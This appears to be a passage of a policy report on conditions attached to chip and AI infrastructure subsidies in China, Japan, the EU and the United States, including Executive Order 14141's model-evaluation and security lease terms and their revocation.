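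In November 2025, Nvidia put its share of the Chinese market at zero, down from 95% in 2022. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's figure unless Nvidia left out some of its less powerful chips or IDC counted chips that reached China by other routes. IDC also counts every processor equally, so its shares do not measure how much of China's compute each company supplies.

Chinese chipmakers would probably sell more if they could make more. SMIC cannot expand its advanced production freely because US export controls limit its access to tools. James (2026) warned in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited chip output could delay the national data center network, which the draft plan schedules for 2028. In November the United States tightened its controls again. Industry insiders told Yicai Global (*Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid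 Tighter US Export Controls*) that the new rule could disrupt AI chip supply in the short term, depending on how strictly officials enforce it and how much domestic manufacturers can produce.

Requiring data centres to buy domestic chips increases demand immediately, but SMIC cannot quickly increase production. Until it can, the main effects are longer waits and higher prices for data centre owners, and more revenue for Huawei to invest.

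### Chinese tools in chip plants

Chinese machines made up about 35% of the tools installed at chip plants in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Their share of sales was only about 23% (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). If both figures covered the same machines, the average Chinese tool would cost little more than half as much as the average foreign one, which suggests that Chinese suppliers are strongest in the simpler steps of chipmaking.

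Chinese toolmakers are making progress in etching, a more advanced step that removes material from a wafer to form the transistors. Naura, the country's largest toolmaker, has etching tools in use for 14-nanometre production and is testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. One of Reuters' sources said the 50% rule had sped up this work.

Lithography is much further behind. In 2025, state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts. The orders were worth about 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan (less than $300,000) each. Advanced lithography machines cost tens of millions of dollars, so most of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler equipment.

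YMTC plans to buy up to 70% of the tools for its fourth plant from Chinese suppliers, well above the share in its existing operations (Wang 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). But its advanced memory still depends on some foreign equipment (Li 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*).

### What AI developers have said and asked for

Chinese developers have mostly objected in private. Several technology groups complained to regulators about the cost of running Huawei and Cambricon chips, according to *China offers tech giants cheap power*, China Economic Review's summary of the Financial Times report. The electricity discounts came after these complaints. Developers also know Nvidia's software well and have been reluctant to rewrite their programs for another supplier's chips.

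Training is harder to move to domestic chips than inference (running a finished model for users). A company can spread inference over many separate machines, but to train a large model it must keep thousands of processors working together for weeks, which requires very reliable chips, connections and software. Nvidia still led in training frontier models in July 2026, when Chinese suppliers' share of the market passed 50% (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A developer can therefore fill most of its data centres with Chinese chips and still depend on Nvidia to train its next model.

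In the summer of 2026, the largest Chinese developers sought permission to buy Nvidia's H200, a processor older than the B300 but far better than the H20. They probably would not have done so if domestic chips had met their needs.

### Exemptions and ways around the conditions

The government partly agreed. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they applied and stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000. IDC's figures imply that Chinese buyers received about 2 million AI processors in the first half of the year, so 200,000 would be about a tenth of six months' supply. TechNews' *中國擬有條件放寬輝達 AI 晶片採購禁令，實際數量可能不及市場需求一半* (2026) suggested that the permitted purchases might meet less than half of demand.

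Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Chinese officials granted import licences case by case. Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips but required most of them to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Two people told Liu (*China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*) that officials may later make a similar exception for an Nvidia chip built for high-end professional computers.

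The companies named in these reports are all among China's best-known AI developers. A start-up that rents from a state-funded data centre has much less influence over officials than they do, and may have to use whatever chips are installed there.

Developers can also use foreign chips outside China. A ByteDance team in Beijing, for example, can train a model over the internet on Nvidia processors in Malaysia. This need not break any Chinese rule. The reported guidance concerns state-funded Chinese projects, and the Shanghai policy that set the 70% target also encourages companies to explore building computing capacity overseas and linking it with capacity at home.

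The United States has done more than China to close this route. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). If the rule works, more Chinese developers will have to rely on data centres in China, where Beijing's conditions apply.

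### How the Chinese mechanism differs from the American one

| | CHIPS Act grants | China's reported conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipients | Chipmakers | Data centre owners and chipmakers |
| What the government restricts | Where recipients expand and whom they work with | What recipients buy |
| Source of the rule | Statute, regulation and contract | Mostly unpublished guidance |
| Consequence of a breach | Repayment of the award | Removing chips, a suspended project or a refused permit |
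| Effect on AI developers | Indirect, through the supply of chips | Direct, if they own or rent the data centre |

The Chinese condition applies at the data centre, so it does not have to pass through a chain of contracts as a US condition would. When Alibaba builds a subsidised data centre for its own models, it is both the subsidy recipient and the AI developer, so the condition determines which hardware its engineers use.

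Compliance is also easier to check. An inspector can see whether a server contains Huawei or Nvidia processors, and a tender shows which tools a chip plant intends to buy, while the Commerce Department has to find out about new production lines in another country. An owner might still hide foreign chips or misreport purchases, but only at a site that local officials can visit.

Without published rules, Chinese officials have more freedom than their American counterparts. They can exempt DeepSeek one month and tighten the requirement the next without amending a regulation. This is a serious drawback for companies. One that orders Nvidia chips legally may have to remove them halfway through construction, with little basis for an appeal because there is no published text. Many would avoid foreign chips to be safe, even where the guidance did not apply, so the condition may affect more purchases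 than it formally covers.

### Separating the conditions from US export controls

Chinese buyers have at least three reasons to choose domestic technology. US controls make some foreign products unavailable, Beijing restricts imports of others, and the conditions on state support apply to some of those that buyers can still get. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to the US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the approval Chinese companies need to import Nvidia's products. It does not estimate how much each contributed.

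US controls first stalled H200 sales. By the time President Trump agreed to allow them, Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips, according to an Associated Press story carried in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The Chinese government was then the main obstacle until the deliveries of August 2026, but it acted through import approvals, which also bind companies that receive no subsidy. The clearest effects of the subsidy condition itself are that owners had to remove foreign chips and that they suspended projects, but nobody has published a count of the chips or the projects.

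The evidence on tools is somewhat better, because American, Japanese, South Korean and European companies can still sell many types to China. When a plant buys a Chinese machine even though a foreign one is available, the 50% rule is a plausible reason. Reuters' sources reported that plants were making this choice because of the rule.

However, the rule probably explains little of the rise from 25% to 35% in 2025. Reuters reported at the end of December that officials had told chipmakers about it "in recent months", and plants order equipment well in advance. A former Naura employee dated the change to 2023, when new US restrictions left Chinese plants with no choice but to work with domestic suppliers. Insiders told Yicai Global that US-led controls had hastened the industry's growth (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). They also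 said that dozens of companies make similar products, so some of the money has paid for duplicated work.

### Independent supply or slower AI

Supporters of the conditions can argue that a new supplier needs customers before its product is good. SMIC used to prefer American tools and gave Chinese toolmakers little chance to test theirs in production. Guaranteed orders let the toolmaker Naura find and fix faults that laboratory tests could not have revealed. Huawei's engineers benefit similarly when large developers run models on their chips and report what fails. The policy also protects China against a future American ban, a reasonable concern after four years of changing export controls.

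The opposing argument is that the conditions reduce China's already scarce compute. Reuters noted that the data centre guidance risked widening China's computing gap with the United States, where companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on Nvidia's best chips. Chinese developers must adapt their software to Chinese chips and use more electricity for the same work, and the state pays part of the extra cost.

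The H200 exemption supports this second argument for now, since the government would not have relaxed its policy for leading developers if domestic chips had been adequate. The gains in etching support the first argument, but over a longer period and more for tools than for AI processors. The tool rule is also better designed, because officials relax it where Chinese equipment is not ready. The data centre guidance has no such reported exception for new projects, so how much harm it does depends heavily on how fast SMIC can expand. If SMIC remains short of advanced tools, Beijing will probably have to keep granting exemptions to the developers it most wants to succeed.

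## Supply duties on subsidised chip plants in Japan and the European Union

Japan and the European Union (EU) attach duties to a subsidised plant's output, whereas China's reported conditions mostly govern what a subsidised company buys. A plant may have to keep producing for a set number of years, or serve certain customers first when chips run short. In principle, a government could use such a duty to direct AI chips to chosen users, though neither Japan nor the EU wrote its rules for that purpose.

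### Ten years of production in Kumamoto

In December 2021 Japan amended a law on 5G networks so that it could also fund advanced chip plants. If the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) certifies a company's plan, a state technology agency called NEDO pays up to half the cost. In return the company must produce for at least ten years, raise output during shortages, keep investing and protect its technology from leaks. If it breaks these terms, METI can withdraw the certification and the company may have to repay the money.

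TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, whose other shareholders include Sony and Denso, was the first large recipient of Japan's chip plant subsidies. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, gets its money under separate arrangements. The dollar figures assume 155 yen to the dollar.

| Plant | State support | Chips | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first plant | Up to ¥476 billion ($3.1 billion) | 12- to 28-nanometre, largely for cars and image sensors | In production since December 2024 |
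| Kumamoto, second plant | Up to ¥732 billion ($4.7 billion) | Originally 6-nanometre and older; 3-nanometre under TSMC's plan of February 2026 | Construction began in October 2025 |
| Rapidus, Chitose | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) planned by March 2028 | 2-nanometre | First prototype transistors in July 2025; volume production planned for 2027 |

The change of plan at the second Kumamoto plant matters most for AI. In February 2026 TSMC's C.C. Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the company wanted to make 3-nanometre chips there, a generation that many AI processors use. METI had approved the aid for a plan based on older chips. A company needs METI's consent to change a certified plan, so the ministry has a chance to renegotiate the terms. But the duty to produce for ten years doesn't reserve the plant for Japanese carmakers, and in normal times TSMC could sell the plant's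 output to American AI chip designers.

The duty to raise output is probably the weaker one. In a shortage, a plant that makes the scarce chips is usually already running close to full capacity. New tools take many months to arrive, and a wafer can take about three months to pass through an advanced plant. To help a particular hospital or carmaker quickly, officials would have to change the order in which the plant serves its customers.

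### The special share in Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with technology from IBM. Together they invested only ¥7.3 billion, so the state has paid most of the cost. Rapidus has almost no revenue, so a threat to reclaim its subsidies would put little pressure on it.

A 2025 law allowed the Japanese government to invest in Rapidus, and it committed ¥100 billion in exchange for shares, including a "golden share" that lets it veto certain major decisions however many ordinary shares it holds. The veto is mainly meant to prevent the company and its technology from passing to owners the government considers unsuitable. The US government's shares in Intel carry no comparable veto.

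The government can use its veto to block a sale, but not to make Rapidus produce more of a particular chip or serve a particular customer. Its informal influence is greater, because Rapidus needs trillions of yen more to reach volume production. That influence could matter for AI if the plant succeeds, since AI chip designers such as Tenstorrent and Preferred Networks have said they intend to use the plant.

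### Priority orders in the EU

The EU adopted its own Chips Act in 2023. National governments pay most of the subsidies, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must approve them. The act supports "integrated production facilities", which belong to companies that make their own chips, and "open EU foundries", which offer capacity to unrelated companies. Both types of plant must be the first of their kind in Europe. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for which Germany promised up to €5 billion, follows the foundry model.

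Companies apply for either status voluntarily. Both bring faster permits, but also a duty to accept "priority-rated orders" in a crisis. According to the act's text on EUR-Lex, a crisis is a serious disruption that causes significant chip shortages, which must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products in critical sectors, with serious effects on society, the economy and security. If the Commission finds good evidence of a crisis, it can propose a "crisis stage". National governments then vote on the proposal in the Council by qualified majority. The crisis stage lasts at most 12 months unless they extend it.

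During a crisis stage the Commission can tell a plant to put a particular order ahead of its other work, even if the plant has to break existing contracts. Several limits apply:

- The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have tried to protect itself against the shortage, for instance by holding stocks.
- The customer pays a "fair and reasonable price".
- The Commission may not issue the order if the plant lacks the capacity or technology to fulfil it, or if it would cause the company particular hardship.
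- The company owes no damages for any breach of contract that the order made necessary.

The power also covers other chipmakers that accepted it in return for public support. It can extend to a company that took no subsidy if a foreign government has ordered that company to prioritise certain customers and the order seriously affects critical sectors in Europe. The United States can issue such orders under its Defense Production Act, whether or not a company has received subsidies.

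The EU does not appear to have used its power to issue priority orders. Its best opportunity came in late 2025, when a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, led China to block exports of the company's chips. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. A priority order would have helped little, because Nexperia made many of the wafers in Europe but sent them to China for packaging, and the plants under the Commission's authority were not set up to do that packaging.

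### The proposed revision

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 3 June, would replace the 2023 Chips Act. Parliament referred it to its industry committee, according to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). The EU institutions aim to adopt the proposal by mid-2027, so the 2023 rules still apply.

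The proposal would merge the two categories into the "European semiconductor technology initiative" and open it to makers of materials, equipment and circuit boards and to some chip design. Recipients would have to be "domestic" companies, rely less on foreign suppliers, invest in innovation in the EU and train workers. They would also have to give an assurance that no foreign government's orders could keep them from meeting their EU duties. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all foreign, so how strictly the final law defines "domestic" could affect whether they qualify.

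The rules on priority orders would barely change. A company that refused an order could face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. Over a year of about 250 working days, that comes to at most roughly 1% of annual turnover, which a company selling scarce AI chips at high margins might accept. A company that lost the status would still have the duty for the period originally set.

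Several clauses in the draft appear to cite the wrong article. They refer to the article on joint purchasing by governments instead of the one before it, on priority orders. Under the literal wording, a project that lost its separate "strategic" status would remain subject only to the joint purchasing article, which does not require it to prioritise anything. Lawmakers can easily correct this before adoption.

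AI is far more prominent than in 2023. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) describe six areas for strategic projects, four of which directly concern the supply of AI chips.

| Proposed project | Estimated public and private cost | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | €20–40 billion | A leading-edge plant with advanced packaging |
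| AI chips and systems | Not given | Prototype AI processors and complete server racks |
| Memory plant | €15–30 billion | Memory production, possibly including types linked to AI |
| Leading-edge design | €8–12 billion | Designs for AI processors and other advanced chips |

The manufacturing plant would be an open foundry with the highest priority, but the European Commission expects pilot production only between 2030 and 2033. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* that the proposal would also let the Commission fund large cross-border projects directly. The Commission could then write its own conditions into the funding instead of relying on national governments.

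The EU's internal review board rejected the first version of the impact assessment in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in March, but still thought the Commission had not adequately analysed the risk of inefficient spending. On a related issue, ESIA, the European chip industry's trade association, asks the EU in *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) to replace "rigid restrictions" on moving research results and technology within a corporate group with risk-based rules.

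### Whether a priority order could direct AI chips

Suppose a network of European hospitals urgently needs 3,000 AI processors but cannot buy them because cloud companies have ordered the whole supply. The shortage could trigger the crisis stage only if it came from serious disruption or trade obstacles and stopped essential products from working or reaching their users. A long waiting list would not be enough, even though hospitals belong to a critical sector.

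The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that the threshold for declaring a crisis is high. The European Commission describes "severe allocation shortages" in European industry after manufacturers moved capacity from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but there is no known declaration. A declaration would have achieved little, since, according to the Commission, the EU has no memory production to redirect.

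An AI developer would find it harder than a hospital to qualify for priority. The proposal's 13 critical sectors include health, energy, defence and digital infrastructure. "Datacentres, cloud and AI" appears only on a separate list of industries that use chips, and being on that list gives no right to priority. A cloud provider could argue that it is digital infrastructure, because a related EU law on critical services includes cloud computing and data centres under that term. A company that only trains models would have a weaker case, unless it also supplied a critical sector.

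Even with a crisis declared and an eligible customer, a priority order has to reach a company that can supply a finished processor. A foundry that makes dies for Nvidia cannot simply sell them to a hospital. It can move Nvidia's order up the queue, but Nvidia would still decide who received the processors. The 2023 act gives the Commission no general power over a designer that has not agreed to accept priority orders. The proposal would partly close this gap, because its strategic projects include AI chip design and would be subject to priority orders. If the EU funded both a designer and a foundry, it could give priority orders to both.

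The EU currently lacks the plants to make advanced AI processors. It depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips more advanced than 5 nanometres, according to the European Commission. Intel makes fairly advanced server processors in Ireland, but these are not the accelerators companies use to train large models. The Commission may order only products that a plant is able to make, so its existing power is of almost no use for AI processors.

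Moving one customer to the front of the queue also imposes a loss on another. If a foundry had promised a cloud company 10,000 processors and had to divert 3,000 of them to the hospitals, the foundry would lose little because the hospitals would pay for theirs. The cloud company would receive 3,000 processors late and could not claim damages from the foundry. This may be acceptable in a rare emergency, when the delay protects patients or the electricity supply. It would be much harder to justify if officials routinely used the power to favour one AI developer over another.

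A power designed for AI chips would therefore need a different trigger, such as a specified emergency in which a public body lacked the compute to respond. It would also need a published list of eligible users, a duty that also covered designers, packaging firms and memory makers, and probably compensation for displaced customers. The Commission defends the present power as a proportionate limit on property rights and the freedom to do business, partly because it is a last resort in a declared crisis. That defence would not work for a permanent system of allocation.

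A government could avoid most of these difficulties by paying for priority in advance. The rules on joint purchasing already let the Commission finance production in a crisis on behalf of member states "in exchange for a priority right to the result". A subsidy agreement could similarly reserve, say, 5% of a plant's output for public users at a price set by a formula. The chipmaker would know the cost before signing, and other customers would know not to count on that capacity.

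A supply duty can discourage investment if companies can't predict when it will apply. During the debate on the first act, German industry representatives argued that foreign chipmakers would need to know when the EU might intervene and how this would affect them. A company choosing between Dresden and Arizona may count a vague emergency power against Dresden, even if officials never expect to use it.

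### The Magdeburg plant and the results so far

In June 2023 Germany agreed to support two Intel plants in Magdeburg with about €10 billion. Intel planned to spend more than €30 billion on the site and to make some of its most advanced chips there. It postponed the project by about two years in September 2024, while it was losing money, and cancelled it in July 2025.

Germany had not paid Intel any of the subsidy, and the Commission had not approved it. Taxpayers therefore avoided a large loss, but the government had no leverage over Intel because there was no money to claw back and no plant to which a supply duty could apply. In the United States, by contrast, Intel had received part of its grant before the share deal.

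Intel's Magdeburg plant would probably have been the most advanced chip plant in the EU, and the one where a priority order was most likely to be relevant to AI. Its cancellation also shows the limits of a condition that depends on the plant being built. Germany could withhold the subsidy if Intel did not build, but when Intel ran short of cash and customers, even €10 billion was not enough to make the project worthwhile.

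The European Commission counts more than €52 billion of public and private investment committed to plants under the EU's 2023 Chips Act, but concedes that the loss or delay of major projects shows that European sovereignty "has not yet materially improved". The act was meant to help double the EU's share of the world market to 20% by 2030. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) puts the EU's share of production at less than 10% and criticises the 2023 act for concentrating on huge factories at the expense of advanced design, packaging, materials and demand from industry.

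The Commission's figure of less than 10% counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU. A chip that TSMC's joint venture makes in Dresden might therefore add nothing to the figure, even though a priority order could cover it. The installed capacity of plants in the EU, which the Commission proposes to track, would be a better guide to what a supply duty could deliver.

Japan has made more progress with its largest foreign project. The first Kumamoto plant began production less than three years after construction started. But most of its output is of little use for training AI models, and because the plant opened in December 2024, it is too early to know whether TSMC will keep its ten-year promise.

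## Safety terms for AI data centres on US federal land

The supply duties in Japan and the EU apply to chipmakers. In January 2025 the US government tried to attach conditions further along the supply chain, to data centres. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres on terms that covered security and the evaluation of AI models. President Trump revoked the order that July, before the Energy Department had invited bids for any site.

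### What the order offered

The government offered land but no money, according to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Winning bidders would pay market value for the land and cover the cost of power lines, environmental reviews and the eventual removal of their buildings. Their main benefit would be speed. The departments were to favour sites near high-voltage lines, and federal agencies were to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025. This is a subsidy only in a loose sense, but a developer short of electricity may value a quick connection more than a grant.

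The offer was for "frontier" data centres, meaning those able to develop a model that roughly matches the best of its time. Each department was to find at least three sites by 28 February 2025, invite bids by 31 March and choose winners by 30 June. The leases would set targets to start construction by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

### The lease terms and who had to comply

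| Subject | Requirement | Who had to comply | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security | Leaseholders in general | All work at the site |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the government's AI Safety Institute | Owners or operators of frontier data centres | No date given |
| Clean power | Obtain enough new clean generation for the site | Companies building, owning or operating the site | By the time the data centre ran |
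| US-made chips | Buy an "appropriate share", or plan to approve such chips for use | AI developers that both owned and operated the data centre | While equipping it |
| Investors | Report sources of capital and exclude people the government considers a security risk | Leaseholders in general | Construction and operation |
| Government use | Give the government access to models for national security work | Owners or operators of AI data centres | Once models existed |

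Before any lease was signed, bidders had to submit a security plan and describe the frontier training they expected at the site. The departments had to consider both when choosing winners.

The standards in the lease would cover buildings, equipment, data and model weights (the numbers that determine what a trained model does). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a body within NIST that tested advanced models, would help choose the standards from existing ones. The Defense Department also had a year to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its sites. The Energy Department had to apply much the same rules at its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

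The memorandum with AISI was meant to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. AISI would look for national security risks and "other significant risks", but the order set no pass mark and did not require a company to delay or change a model that did badly in the evaluations.

The clean power term was much more exact, because the new supply had to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour. A 1-gigawatt site running constantly uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Even if a solar farm generated all of that between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., the owner would still need batteries or another clean source for the other 14 hours.

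By contrast, the departments had not yet decided what share of US-made chips was "appropriate". The requirement covered only leading-edge logic chips, so it did not help American memory plants. A processor die from TSMC's Phoenix plant would probably have counted even if TSMC had packaged it in Taiwan, because the test was where the chip was fabricated.

The departments could also have left terms out, because they had to require them only as far as they judged this consistent with their legal powers and with national security or the public interest.

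### Why this is a close precedent

A land lease avoids most of the chain of contracts that separates a subsidised chipmaker from an AI developer. If a developer built its own data centre on federal land, the company that signed the lease would also train the models, hold their weights and decide whether evaluators could test them.

However, many developers rent their data centres, which leaves a gap. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of a planned 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, will build, own and operate the buildings. It announced that the campus would be on the site of the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, which is federal land.

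If the terms of January 2025 had applied there, SB Energy would have had to sign the memorandum with AISI but OpenAI would not, because the terms bound only companies with a contract with the Defense or Energy department. SB Energy could not have let AISI test OpenAI's models unless its contract with OpenAI provided for that. The chip-buying term would have bound neither company, since SB Energy is not an AI developer and OpenAI would not own the data centre. The government could have closed the gap by requiring SB Energy, as landlord, to pass the terms on to its tenants.

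### From the order to its revocation

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's broader order on AI safety, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. The security standards for federal sites were supposed to draw on guidelines developed under that earlier order. Executive Order 14141 itself stayed in force for another six months.

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked companies, in a Federal Register notice, for their views on building AI infrastructure on its land, "solely for information and planning purposes". The notice listed 16 possible sites, far more than the three the department had to find, according to *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie. The department was due to invite bids by the end of March and choose winners by a deadline in June, but it missed both deadlines.

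Trump's Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), replaced Biden's order on 23 July 2025. It revoked the earlier order in a single sentence that gave no reason. The next day the Energy Secretary chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) announced the first invitation to bid, for the Idaho site, on 8 September. Invitations for the other three sites followed by the end of October.

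### Which terms survived

The new order kept the offer of federal land and faster permits, and added possible loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centres and their suppliers. It dropped almost all of the earlier conditions.

| Term of January 2025 | Order of July 2025 | Site offers of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards, including for model weights | Only a general proviso about security on military land | Site security rules, and reviews of network connections at Savannah River |
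| Model evaluation | None | None known |
| New clean power | None; gas and coal equipment can receive support | New generation, with a preference for nuclear and geothermal |
| US-made chips | No duty to buy them; chip plants can receive support | None known |
| Limits on foreign investors | None | Majority US ownership at Oak Ridge and Savannah River |
| Developer pays its own costs | None | Kept |

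One clause of the July order may discourage agencies from attaching safety conditions to aid. Federal aid is exempt from environmental review if the agency has no substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and detailed safety terms could look like control. The risk is small for most projects, because agencies are to presume that aid below half of a project's cost does not give them substantial control.

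The limits on foreign influence survived best. According to *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the documents by the procurement service Sweetspot, bidders at Oak Ridge had to be majority American-owned and disclose foreign connections, and the restrictions on foreign entities extended to future tenants. The draft lease also required compliance with security rules and let the government end the lease in a national emergency. For Savannah River, Sweetspot lists foreign-influence reviews of bidders and cybersecurity reviews of network connections. These rules seem designed mainly to protect the government's own nuclear sites and networks, and they may do little to stop someone from stealing a tenant's model weights.

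Other priorities had changed too. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that the Idaho site's aims included "secure" computing infrastructure, but bidders could choose whether to offer the government computing resources. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* describes rapid deployment as a top priority at the Idaho site. At Oak Ridge, the most important criteria were the financial return to the government and the bidder's ability to pay.

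By July 2026 the Energy Department had chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah and the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The Paducah commitments in the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) concern electricity, investment and jobs. The leases may contain security terms that the department has not advertised, but it would probably have announced a duty to let the government test AI models.

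### The case that the terms would have raised security

OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with AISI in August 2024. A lease could have made such cooperation a decades-long duty and extended it to developers that had not volunteered. The security standards would also have applied while companies were still designing their buildings, when adding physical barriers or choosing trusted suppliers is cheaper than after thousands of processors are running.

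The government would have had an unusually strong position as landlord, because it could have written inspections into the lease and a company can't move a multibillion-dollar data centre if it dislikes the results. But the order specified no penalty for refusing an evaluation, so that advantage depended on the departments using their discretion.

The terms' main weakness was that they applied only on federal land. SB Energy has options on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the Portsmouth site, and Forster reports that OpenAI's first data centres may go there. SB Energy may have chosen those parcels for ordinary reasons, such as the contamination at the old plant. But a developer could have chosen private land to avoid testing, and the least careful companies would have had the most reason to do so.

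Copies of a model create a similar problem, because a developer might train a model at a well-guarded federal site and then run it in a dozen commercial data centres. The order could be read to protect weights developed at the site wherever they were held, but the departments would have needed to state this explicitly in the lease.

### The case that they would have slowed building

The clean power term would almost certainly have changed the projects now planned. Paducah is to have 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, and SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts in Ohio. Under Biden's order, gas counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide, and the announcements don't mention carbon capture equipment. New nuclear plants would have qualified, but Perkins Coie warned that they take far longer to build than data centres.

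The security rules could also have caused delay. The Defense Department's deadline for its hardware rules was 14 January 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction, so a company might have had to start building without knowing the final requirements, or wait for them.

Model evaluation seems less likely to have delayed construction, since AISI could have tested a model without waiting for a building to be finished. A developer might still have avoided federal land because it feared leaks of its methods or later demands for control over releases.

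Dropping the terms has not made building fast. The first 800 megawatts at the Ohio campus are expected in 2028, and construction at Paducah should finish in 2031, whereas Biden's order had aimed for full capacity by the end of 2027. Power lines, permits and the clean-up of old nuclear sites would have caused delays under either president. Growing local opposition is another obstacle, which officials hope to overcome by using federal land, according to the SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a journalists' society's summary of a press report. In October 2026 an assistant energy secretary was still promoting the Ohio project as a plan, according to Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026).

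### Terms set by executive order

The executive order instructed federal agencies and would have bound companies only once they signed leases. It lasted 190 days without producing any known lease, so revoking it required no negotiation and cost the government nothing. A signed lease would have been harder to undo because the company would also have had rights under it. Even so, the two sides could have agreed to drop the safety terms, as Intel and the Commerce Department did with most of Intel's grant conditions, unless a statute required them.

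The order also barred outsiders from enforcing it, so a safety group or rival developer could not have used it to sue if the Energy Department had offered sites without the evaluation term.

This is an extreme case because every deadline in the order fell after Biden had left office. The work therefore depended entirely on a successor with different priorities. A president who issued similar conditions early in a first term might have signed leases within two years. The leases at Oak Ridge are to run for 20 to 30 years, and those at Savannah River for up to 50.

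No company is known to have bid under the original terms, so there is no evidence of whether developers would have accepted them, or whether AISI had enough staff to test every important model at the sites. The revocation is also weak evidence of the Trump administration's view of model testing, since it removed the clean power and labour provisions too. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of closing it.

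The Energy Department can add safety terms to its leases without a new executive order. Its power to lease land comes from older statutes, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and it can negotiate conditions with each bidder. It has the most leverage before it signs a lease, while the developer still needs the land.

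## Whether chip subsidies could carry AI safety requirements

President Trump revoked the federal land order before any developer had accepted its safety terms. Chip subsidies apply earlier in the supply chain, but TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have already signed agreements with the US government. The government could in principle include a safety term in such agreements, as it did with terms on childcare and profit sharing.

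### Who has proposed it

Very few people seem to have proposed attaching AI safety requirements to chip subsidies. Researchers who want to govern AI through its hardware have mostly considered other ways to impose rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms in four settings: national regulation, bilateral agreements, wider treaties and industry self-regulation. Subsidy agreements are not among them.

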